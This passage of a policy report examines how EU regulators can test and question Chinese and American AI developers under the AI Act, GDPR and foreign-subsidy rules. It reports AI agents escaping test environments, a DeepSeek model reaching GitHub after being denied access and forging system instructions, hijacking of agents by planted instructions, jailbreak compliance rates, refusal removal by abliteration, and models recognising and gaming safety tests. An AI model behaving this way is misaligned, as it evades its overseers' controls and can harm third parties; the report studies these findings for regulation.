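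The Commission wrote to both companies again in October, asking for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on November 24. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

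| | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed; xAI signed the safety chapter; Meta is not on the list | None on the Commission's list; MiniMax reports having signed |
| Training summaries | Published by all the main developers, though not for every model | Published by MiniMax, DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Z.ai; none found from Alibaba or Moonshot |
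| Incident reports to the EU | OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | None publicly known |
| Replies to requests for information | Commission confirms replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | No public information |
| Formal investigations | Reportedly planned for OpenAI and Anthropic | None reported |

The AI Office therefore probably knows far more about the safety of American models than about Chinese ones. The lack of Chinese incident reports is not reassuring. Chinese developers may have had no comparable incidents, but they may also run fewer tests like those that revealed the American incidents. Developers whose models carry no systemic risk also have no duty to report incidents under Article 55.

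The American cases could also decide how much Europe may ask Chinese developers about unreleased models. The Act exempts research before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission prevails, it could ask Moonshot or Alibaba similar questions about models still in testing. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office would usually have to wait until a model was on the market, and by then an open-weight developer may already have published the weights.

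## Testing Chinese models without the developer's help

Officials can often find out what a Chinese model can do without asking its developer. If the weights are public, any agency with enough chips can download and test the model, as European and American agencies do. Legal authority over the developer is therefore most useful for learning what these agencies cannot find out themselves.

### The European tests

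In October 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), confirmed to Politico that they were testing Chinese open-weight models. Neither had spoken publicly about the work before, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The JRC is comparing Chinese models with leading American and European ones. Maciej Berestecki, a Commission spokesperson, told Politico that the study covers their capabilities, performance, limitations and risks. The study is also looking at whether scientists could use the models, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licenses. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, said his agency was testing a couple of Chinese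 models. Neither body appears to have named the models or published any results.

The JRC's results may not help safety officials much, because safety and security were not the main focus of its tests, a second Commission official told Politico. ENISA is more likely to look for dangerous abilities. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that ENISA is also testing how well Mistral's models find, fix and exploit software vulnerabilities. If ENISA gives the Chinese models the same tasks, it can compare them directly with Mistral's models and with the American models it has access to.

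Europe's capacity for this work is still small. In July, the European Commission announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office's regulatory work, but did not expect it to be operational until 2027. ENISA and the JRC are building a testing platform, due by the end of 2026, on which companies in sectors such as energy and finance can try AI tools on mock networks. The platform will help European users of AI more than officials investigating a developer.

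### How ENISA got access to closed American models

ENISA could download GLM-5.2 as soon as Z.ai posted its weights, but it needs consent from OpenAI and Anthropic to test their best models because it cannot download them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic took much longer. It announced in April that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, and provided it in September. In the meantime, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

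Anthropic may not have been responsible for all of the delay. In June, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the company's most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. The administration later lifted the controls on Anthropic's Fable model, but in July Mythos was still available only to a few trusted American organizations and vetted partners. European officials who want to test an American model may therefore need consent from the U.S. government as well as the company.

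Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the company gave ENISA to test, and a version with stricter safeguards would give different results. With an open-weight model, the testers choose the version and settings themselves.

### What the AI Act lets Europe test

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the power to test a model to the Commission, acting through the AI Office, not to ENISA. There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power on any model. The Next Web and Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* both describe ENISA's access as an early use of Article 55, but that article only sets out duties for providers.

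Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the answers to a request for information under Article 91 were not enough;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model that carries systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member countries. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the testing.

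Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. For a Chinese open-weight model, the dialogue could be more useful than access, since the AI Office can already download the model but not the developer's test results.

Even when a model's weights are public, the AI Office could use Article 92 to ask for source code that the developer has kept private, or to test the developer's own chatbot with any filters the company has added. It might also ask for copies of the model saved at different points in training, which would show when a dangerous ability appeared. Article 92 mentions neither these copies nor training data. A developer could argue that the copies fall outside "technical means and tools", and officials would probably have to ask about training data under Article 91.

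The AI Office's power to evaluate models is weak for an open-weight model without systemic risk. The Office could evaluate such a model only to check compliance, and running a model is a poor way to check its provider's copyright policy or training summary.

### What CAISI found without any authority

CAISI has no legal power over Chinese developers, yet it has published the most detailed government tests of their models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025 by CAISI's parent agency, summarizes the first of them. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private tests that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The main results were:

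- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
- CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working with. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
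- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The announcement was plainly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That is a reason to treat its emphasis with caution, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain.

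CAISI went on to test newer Chinese models. The table gives some results beyond the estimates of how many months they trail.

| Model | Published | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Only slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Scored 44% on a private software engineering benchmark, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
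| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in 10 tasks that involved writing exploits |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks; the leading models did so in 20 on average |

An evaluator who tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have seen little of its censorship. CAISI also tested the model in Spanish and Arabic and found very little censorship, but nobody seems to have published similar results for most European languages.

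### How CAISI tests a downloaded model

For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It used the settings Z.ai recommended and a compressed version of the model that appeared to be the one Z.ai serves to customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check its setup. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores on those benchmarks fell by 5 to 10%.

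To combine many benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task together. The chance that a model solves a task is

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which is about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

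Estimates of how far V4 Pro trails American models depend on the benchmarks used. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. V4 Pro did much worse on those two than on the mathematics benchmarks, where it nearly matched the leading models.

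The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap between American and Chinese models while CAISI showed a widening one. The objection is partly fair for the trend, which depends on the benchmarks and on which models CAISI counts as being at the frontier. It is weaker for V4 Pro's scores, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. This makes open models useful for settling disputes between governments. The JRC could check most of CAISI's public results without help from CAISI or DeepSeek.

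Europe also has a reason not to depend on CAISI. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in an August 2026 letter that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda. Khanna (2026) also noted that CAISI had lost two directors since April, one after four days, and cited press reports that officials had blocked it from publishing some assessments.

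### What testers cannot learn from the weights

A team with a model's weights can measure what the model can do, what it refuses to do, and how easily prompts can overcome those refusals. A safety official would also want information that only the developer has.

| What an official wants to know | From downloaded weights | From the developer under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes, though a poor setup makes the model look weaker | Evaluation results, if the model carries systemic risk |
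| Refusals and resistance to misuse | Yes, for the model without outside filters | Records of adversarial testing, if the model carries systemic risk |
| Training data | Hints at most | A public summary from every provider; more detail from those that must keep full documentation |
| Internal safety tests | No | Yes, if the model carries systemic risk |
| Incidents during development | No, though tests can reveal similar behavior | Disputed for models still in research |
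| Safeguards on the developer's own service | No | Yes, through an evaluation under Article 92 |
| Unreleased models | No | Usually not until the model reaches the EU market |

Testing a model's weights can fill some large gaps in what its developer publishes. Z.ai gave no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards. The American agency CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. It also found that none of 31 publicly known agent-hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a better result than it had reported for DeepSeek's models.

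However, measuring refusals shows only what a malicious user can get with the least effort. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals using a technique called abliteration, and CAISI did not test models altered in this way. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, thousands of open models without their safeguards are already in circulation. Some users will not even need an altered model, since the UK's AISI got around DeepSeek's hacking safeguards simply by asking again, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI.

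Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of being tested to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A good safety score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Access through the developer would not solve this, but the developer's records of the model's behavior in ordinary use would help.

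#### Training data

DeepSeek published R1's weights without its complete training data or code, as EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign policy research institute, points out. Testers can look for traces of the data in a model's answers, but such traces are hard to interpret. If a DeepSeek model wrote very much like one of OpenAI's, DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's model. But DeepSeek has also said, as Stanford CRFM records, that some of the web pages it crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and training on those pages could produce the same resemblance. Only DeepSeek's records of where its data came from could show which explanation was right.

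#### Internal tests and incidents

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to Arab48. Only nine of those 31 had published results by the time of release. SemiAnalysis counted specific findings about a particular model, not general statements that a company had tested for safety. The researchers warned that this does not prove that the companies did no tests. A regulator with the right to see the records could tell whether a developer ran no tests or kept the results private, which an outsider cannot do.

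Incidents are even harder to see from outside. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026. DeepSeek, the most open, reported that one of its models had reached GitHub, a code-sharing site, after DeepSeek had denied it access through other channels. It also reported that the model had tried to forge system instructions and had brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems during training. None of the papers described a model breaking out of a properly secured test environment or attacking another organization, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

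Independent testers can sometimes discover behavior that a developer did not report. When the American startup Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August, the model immediately looked for help on GitHub. Khanna described this as an escape from the test environment. Colville explains that Frontier Security had misconfigured the environment and left GitHub accessible, so the incident is better evidence of Kimi K3's tendencies than of its ability to break out. Moonshot had not mentioned this tendency in its own account.

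### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, European testers would lose their easiest source of information. Alibaba, a leading developer, has clearly shifted toward closed models, though not consistently. It kept Qwen 3.7 closed, announced on July 19, 2026 that Qwen 3.8 would be open, and then kept its large Qwen 4 model closed. The shift is not industry-wide, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to publish weights for their main models.

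Other developers could do the same for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, argues that Chinese developers spread open models to make other countries dependent on them and have now begun to charge for their use. Beijing's position is mixed. President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a Shanghai conference in July, but Reuters had reported that the Ministry of Commerce held talks in June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones.

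Testing of Kimi K3 was limited before its weights were out. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23. Because of the way Kimi K3 was set up online, they ran only some of their hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. Article 92 could in principle have given the AI Office better access, but within those 11 days the Office would have had to show that it had grounds for an evaluation, consult the Board and give Moonshot a deadline.

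The power would be much more useful for a model that stays closed but remains on sale in Europe, such as Qwen 4. The AI Office could take months over its request, and nobody could bypass the developer by downloading the weights. The power would be useless for a model offered only in China, because the Act does not cover it. Legal experts on a panel in May, according to a journal of China's Supreme People's Court, proposed limiting the most sensitive models to domestic use or not releasing them at all.

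## Acting when a developer refuses or its government forbids an answer

The AI Office can download and test many Chinese models without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's cooperation to examine training records, internal safety tests and closed models such as Qwen 4. A developer that refuses risks fines and exclusion from the European market. These threats are serious only for a company with offices or paying customers in Europe. Even if a developer is willing to answer, its own government may forbid it.

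### What each sanction can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model.

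The percentage sets the limit only for companies with an annual turnover above €500 million. A startup with a turnover of €100 million could owe €15 million, or 15% of its annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could owe €150 million. Alibaba's group turnover is well over $100 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be more than $3 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

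Collecting a fine is harder than imposing one. Courts in EU countries can enforce the Commission's fines against a company's European offices, bank accounts and money owed by customers. DeepSeek has no European office, and the Vienna firm that represents it does not take on its liability. GDPR fines can be larger, at up to 4% of turnover, but they are no easier to collect. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against fining DeepSeek in 2025 because she could not have enforced the penalty in China, according to a Bloomberg report in The Spokesman-Review.

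An unpaid fine could still cause trouble later, for instance if the developer wanted to open an office in Paris or sell to a European bank. A small research company may not care much about that, but Alibaba, which already sells cloud services in Europe, probably would.

In serious cases, the Commission can also tell a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, but the provider has to carry this out. It can easily stop serving a closed model to Europeans. With an open-weight model, it can delete the files from its own Hugging Face page but cannot reach copies on other people's machines. Officials could ask Hugging Face to remove the files, though this would leave the many derivatives other developers have published under their own names.

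A GDPR order against a company covers only that company's own handling of personal data. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in force after a year, but it does not affect Italian companies that run R1 on their own servers.

| Sanction | Developer with European offices or revenue | Developer with no EU assets | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under the AI Act or GDPR | The authorities can collect it | Hard to collect, but may complicate a later move into Europe | No effect |
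| Restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act | Loses European sales | Works if the developer complies or another company blocks the service | Can end official downloads and updates, but existing copies keep working |
| GDPR order to stop processing data | Must change or close the service | Works if the developer complies or another company blocks the service | No effect |

The AI Act gives older models until August 2027 to comply, which further weakens its sanctions, since few people will still be using R1 or the original V3 for frontier work by then.

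A fine or ban helps a technical channel only if the developer would rather answer questions than face it, so the threat is usually more useful than the penalty. A permanent ban leaves the developer little reason to keep answering. South Korea's regulator avoided this problem by telling DeepSeek what it had to do to have its app restored.

### The Berlin notices

After ruling out a fine, Kamp tried to reach DeepSeek through companies that do have offices in the EU. Under her request of May 6, 2025, DeepSeek could keep both its apps in Germany and its servers in China if it met the GDPR's conditions for sending personal data abroad. The EU has never formally found that China protects personal data about as well as the EU does (an "adequacy decision"), so DeepSeek had to show that it had put equivalent protections in place itself.

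DeepSeek did not persuade the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection that German users' data is protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's. Her press release (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that any Chinese company could. Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights in China.

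Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek ignored the request, but the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, describes a refusal. Kamp's complaint that DeepSeek had not provided "convincing evidence" suggests that the company sent something, though no such material has become public.

On June 27, Kamp sent notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which run the two main app stores in Europe. She did so under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a hosting service. The service must review the report promptly and decide what to do. A notice from a regulator is no more binding than one from a private citizen. Kamp had coordinated with the data protection authorities of three other German states and informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Digital Services Act in Germany.

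Apple and Google declined to block the app. The annual report does not give their reasons. Kamp's office planned to use the stores' internal complaints procedure under Article 20. It could then go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21, but that body cannot impose a binding decision either.

The stores may have had doubts about the law. Christakis objects that no "transfer" takes place when a user in Berlin types directly into a service run from China. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, a company covered by the GDPR must hold the data and pass them to another company outside the EU. Someone typing a question into a chatbot is a customer rather than such a company, so the data's first step, from Berlin to Hangzhou, is not a transfer under this test.

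DeepSeek's privacy policy leaves the question open. In a passage Christakis quotes, it says that the movement of data to China "may be a direct provision" by the user or a transfer by DeepSeek or a third party.

Kamp's case partly answers this objection. Her office also complained that DeepSeek passes users' data to Chinese processors, companies that handle data on its behalf. That looks much more like a transfer, because one company gives data it holds to another. South Korea's regulator had found DeepSeek passing users' data to a company linked to ByteDance. But Kamp's press release describes the whole flow to China as one unlawful transfer, and an app store's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to remove a popular app on that basis.

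Christakis and Raj worry more broadly that notices like Kamp's turn Apple and Google into judges of complicated privacy disputes. Such notices could also split the EU's single market. If the stores had agreed to remove DeepSeek's app, it might have disappeared in Germany but stayed available in Austria.

Even a complete success would have achieved little for AI safety. Germans could still have used DeepSeek's website and downloaded its weights, and DeepSeek would have had less reason to talk to the Berlin office. The method would do more against a closed model that reaches its users through European cloud companies or app stores, since those companies can stop offering it and have assets that regulators can reach.

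### How much DeepSeek needs Europe

DeepSeek's users are mostly elsewhere. Christakis and Raj report January 2026 estimates from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which gave DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market and large shares in Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). It had 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria and 18% in Ethiopia. In Africa, people used DeepSeek two to four times as much as in other regions. Adoption in Europe and North America was low. (Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its own staff from using it, but these estimates are not especially flattering to Microsoft.)

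Christakis and Raj also compare European enforcement with downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, which rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. They conclude that the regulators had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's global growth.

The download figure is weak evidence about the regulators, because the Garante and Kamp both acted against the chatbot, and no European data protection authority had tried to restrict downloads of the weights. European downloads may even have contributed to the increase. The market shares are better evidence, but they support a more limited conclusion, that DeepSeek can grow very quickly without Europe and so can withstand losing its European chatbot users.

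DeepSeek appointed a representative after the Greek ruling and translated its terms for Italy, which suggests that it values access to Europe enough to pay for lawyers and translations, but not enough to move its servers. It would probably agree to provide documents it already has, but might refuse to disclose sensitive details about how it trained its best model.

Europeans are coming to depend on Chinese models. According to Christakis, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face (existing models trained further for a particular purpose) were based on Chinese models by early 2026. In October, LB.ua, citing Politico, reported that a leading German technology company was dropping Mistral in favor of Chinese open models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software.

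This growing use makes the threat of a withdrawal order less credible. If the Commission told Alibaba to withdraw an open Qwen model, it would almost certainly alarm the European companies that had built products on it. Those companies would keep their copies but lose support and updates, and they might wonder whether they could still lawfully sell their products. Alibaba would lose very little revenue, since it had given the weights away.

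Regulators have more leverage over a developer with paying European customers. A European manufacturer that buys access to a closed model will want the documentation that the AI Act requires, and can switch suppliers if the developer does not provide it. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba in keeping their best models closed, they will have more European revenue to lose. That would increase Europe's leverage, but its testers would no longer be able to download those models.

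### Chinese companies that need the European market

Other Chinese companies have put up with far more intrusive European demands than DeepSeek has faced. The clearest example comes from the Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR), which lets the Commission investigate whether money from a non-EU government has given a company an unfair advantage in Europe.

JD.com, China's largest retailer by revenue, offered €2.2 billion for CECONOMY, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics stores. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) describes how long JD.com was willing to wait for approval. It announced its offer in July 2025 and spent about eight and a half months in preliminary contacts with the Commission before formally notifying the deal in April 2026. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in May, sent JD.com its provisional objections in July, and cleared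 the purchase with conditions by late November.

The Commission found that JD.com had received preferential financing, tax incentives and grants from the Chinese government. JD.com agreed to offer its logistics and technology services to CECONOMY's competitors on the same terms to get more than 1,000 stores, which are hard to get any other way.

Some Chinese companies have abandoned bids for individual contracts rather than face months of document requests. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) reports that the train maker CRRC withdrew from a Bulgarian tender, and the solar company LONGi from a Romanian one, after the Commission opened in-depth investigations of their bids.

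AI developers range between these cases. Alibaba has cloud customers and a well-known brand to protect in Europe. MiniMax also seems to want the market, since it publishes compliance documents for its European customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot give away their best models, so they look more like CRRC and LONGi, with even less at stake. The AI Office will therefore probably learn most from the companies with the most European business to lose, which may not be the ones with the most capable models.

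### China's rules on answering foreign authorities

A Chinese developer that wants to answer may need permission from Beijing. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal data. According to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*, companies have also cited Article 31 of the Data Security Law and Article 28 of the law on state secrets against European requests. Both provisions limit the export of sensitive data.

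The approval rule is broad enough to cover an AI Office request for training records kept in Hangzhou, if Beijing regards the AI Office as a law enforcement body. So far the rule has not stopped Chinese developers from answering foreign regulators. DeepSeek told the South Korean regulator where its users' prompts went and fixed weaknesses the regulator had found in its systems. It also described its training methods to AGCM. There is no public record of whether it asked for approval either time. Beijing may have approved the answers, or it may not have considered them worth controlling.

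Regulations China introduced in spring 2026 allow the Ministry of Justice to declare that a foreign government is improperly applying its law outside its own territory, and then to forbid everyone from helping it do so. Such an order names the foreign measure and prohibits cooperation outright, so it is stronger than the Data Security Law, which leaves a company to work out for itself whether it needs permission. Geopolitechs reads the ban as covering the company's lawyers, technicians and service providers too.

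The ministry first used the regulations against the European Union on May 15, 2026, a little over a month after they took effect.

### The Nuctech case

Nuctech, a state-backed Chinese company, makes the X-ray scanners that check luggage and cargo at many European borders. It claims more than 90% of the European market, according to HotNews.ro's *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing*. In April 2024, Commission officials investigating possible Chinese subsidies inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands. They took laptops and phones and asked for the contents of employees' mailboxes.

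The mailboxes were on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech refused to provide them, saying that this would break Chinese law. Under the FSR, a company that obstructs an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*.

Nuctech's European companies asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and suspend it until the court had ruled. On August 12, 2024, the court's president refused to suspend it. As Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) explains, Nuctech had not shown that handing over the documents would force it to break Chinese law. The president also rejected its claim that the Polish and Dutch companies had no access to the servers.

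The vice-president of the EU's Court of Justice rejected Nuctech's appeal on March 21, 2025. To get a suspension, a company has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the court treated Chinese fines as a financial loss, which a company can usually recover from. It also found the other risks Nuctech raised, criminal penalties and the loss of its business licenses, too uncertain or too poorly supported.

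In these rulings, the judges decided only whether to suspend the Commission's demands temporarily, and they relied heavily on the weakness of Nuctech's evidence. Geopolitechs goes further than the judges did when it takes the rulings to mean that Chinese law is no excuse for refusing a European investigation. The General Court heard the main case in mid-April 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June. It still has to decide whether the Commission may make a company's European branch fetch data from its Chinese parent at all.

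The Commission moved to an in-depth investigation in December 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Justice responded with its May order, which classified the Commission's cross-border steps in the case as improper and barred all organizations and individuals from assisting with them. The ministry accused the Commission of demanding "broad and unnecessary" information and of targeting Chinese companies.

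The order partly fills the gap in Nuctech's evidence. In 2024 the company had to persuade European judges that Chinese law might punish it, and now it can show them an official prohibition that names its case. The judges may still decide that a company operating in Europe has to bear the consequences of its home country's laws, and the Commission has long treated companies that way.

In trade investigations, when a company or its bank withholds information, the Commission can use other available facts and assume the worst. Geopolitechs traces the practice to an investigation of coated paper in 2010 and 2011. Chinese banks had not fully disclosed how they assessed loans to paper producers, so the Commission compared the interest rates on those loans with the rates lower-rated companies paid in Taiwan. It concluded that the producers had received large subsidies, and the EU courts upheld the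 decision. Chinese banks and the state export insurer Sinosure later withheld documents in investigations of glass fiber fabrics, and in 2023 the General Court again sided with the Commission.

### What a similar order would mean for an AI developer

The May order covers the Nuctech investigation, not enforcement of the AI Act, and the two differ in several important ways. Simmons & Simmons expects the courts' final position and any reaction from Beijing to affect other fields where European officials ask for data held abroad, possibly including AI.

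Computers in Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands could access the mailboxes. The FSR lets inspectors demand any information that the inspected company can access, wherever it is stored. DeepSeek has no European office, so inspectors would have no local computer to use. Alibaba would be more exposed to this approach if the AI Office had an equivalent power over models.

Some documents may already be outside China. An order from Beijing could forbid a developer from sending new material, but it would have much less effect on the technical documentation that an EU representative already holds in Vienna. MiniMax and Z.ai also list Singapore companies as their providers, and documents kept in Singapore may not count as data stored in China. Beijing could still pressure the people in China who run these companies. Even so, officials have a good reason to insist on complete documentation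 before any dispute begins.

Beijing would also find it harder to claim discrimination, as it did over the FSR, because the AI Office sent its August requests to American and European companies as well as Chinese ones.

JD.com's case suggests that Beijing intervenes selectively. The Commission opened its in-depth investigation of JD.com in the same month that the Ministry of Justice issued the Nuctech order. JD.com nevertheless gave the Commission enough to reach a settlement, and there is no public sign that Beijing tried to stop it. Beijing could allow or block answers about frontier AI, depending on the question. A question about copyright policy is unlikely to worry Beijing, but one about how a model learned to break into computer networks might, because the government could regard the answer as a matter of national security.

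If Beijing did forbid an answer, assuming the worst would help the Commission less than it does in trade cases, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the trade rule that allows it. For example, Moonshot might be unable to say how much computing power it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may or may not have passed the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still designate the model as carrying systemic risk based on its capabilities, and Moonshot would then have to carry out safety tests and risk assessments.

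In the paper case, the Commission needed a number for a tariff and used a pessimistic guess. In an AI case, it would want to know what Moonshot saw in its tests. Assuming the worst would give it a legal conclusion but no test results. At most, it could tell European companies to treat the model with caution, and its own testers could justify that advice better by running the weights.

The Data Security Law does allow disclosure with the Chinese authorities' approval, so for sensitive questions the AI Office may have to persuade officials in Beijing as well as the developer. The Ministry of Commerce said in May that it wanted to settle the Nuctech dispute through dialogue, though it also promised to protect Chinese companies.

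Retaliation is a real possibility. After Nuctech's British competitor Smiths Detection complained, the Commission opened an investigation in 2009 and imposed tariffs on Nuctech's scanners. Beijing then investigated Smiths and imposed duties on it, HotNews.ro reports.

### American limits on what Europe can see

The United States has also cut Europeans off from frontier models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models on the orders of the Department of Commerce, which cited national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) that users in Europe were among those affected. The Commission said it was assessing the effects and warned against measures that discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, called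 Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

This order restricted access to models. There is no public case of the US government forbidding an American company to answer the AI Office's questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission in November. But the AI Office also has the power to evaluate models, and for that it needs access. A similar order could stop Anthropic from giving European testers a model that the AI Act requires it to provide, and Anthropic would then face conflicting demands from two governments, much as Nuctech does. ENISA's long wait for Mythos shows how testing could be delayed even without an open conflict.

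EU judges have been no more willing to let American law block a request for documents. On February 26, 2026, the Commission ordered the chip and software company Broadcom to hand over documents in an inquiry into its licensing practices, including some that American law protects as confidential legal advice. Mondaq's *Broadcom/VMware* explains that the Commission agreed to leave out advice from outside lawyers for now, but still wanted Broadcom's communications with its in-house lawyers. Broadcom asked the General Court to suspend the request, and on August 3 the court refused. As with Nuctech, this was an interim ruling, and the court has yet to decide the main case.

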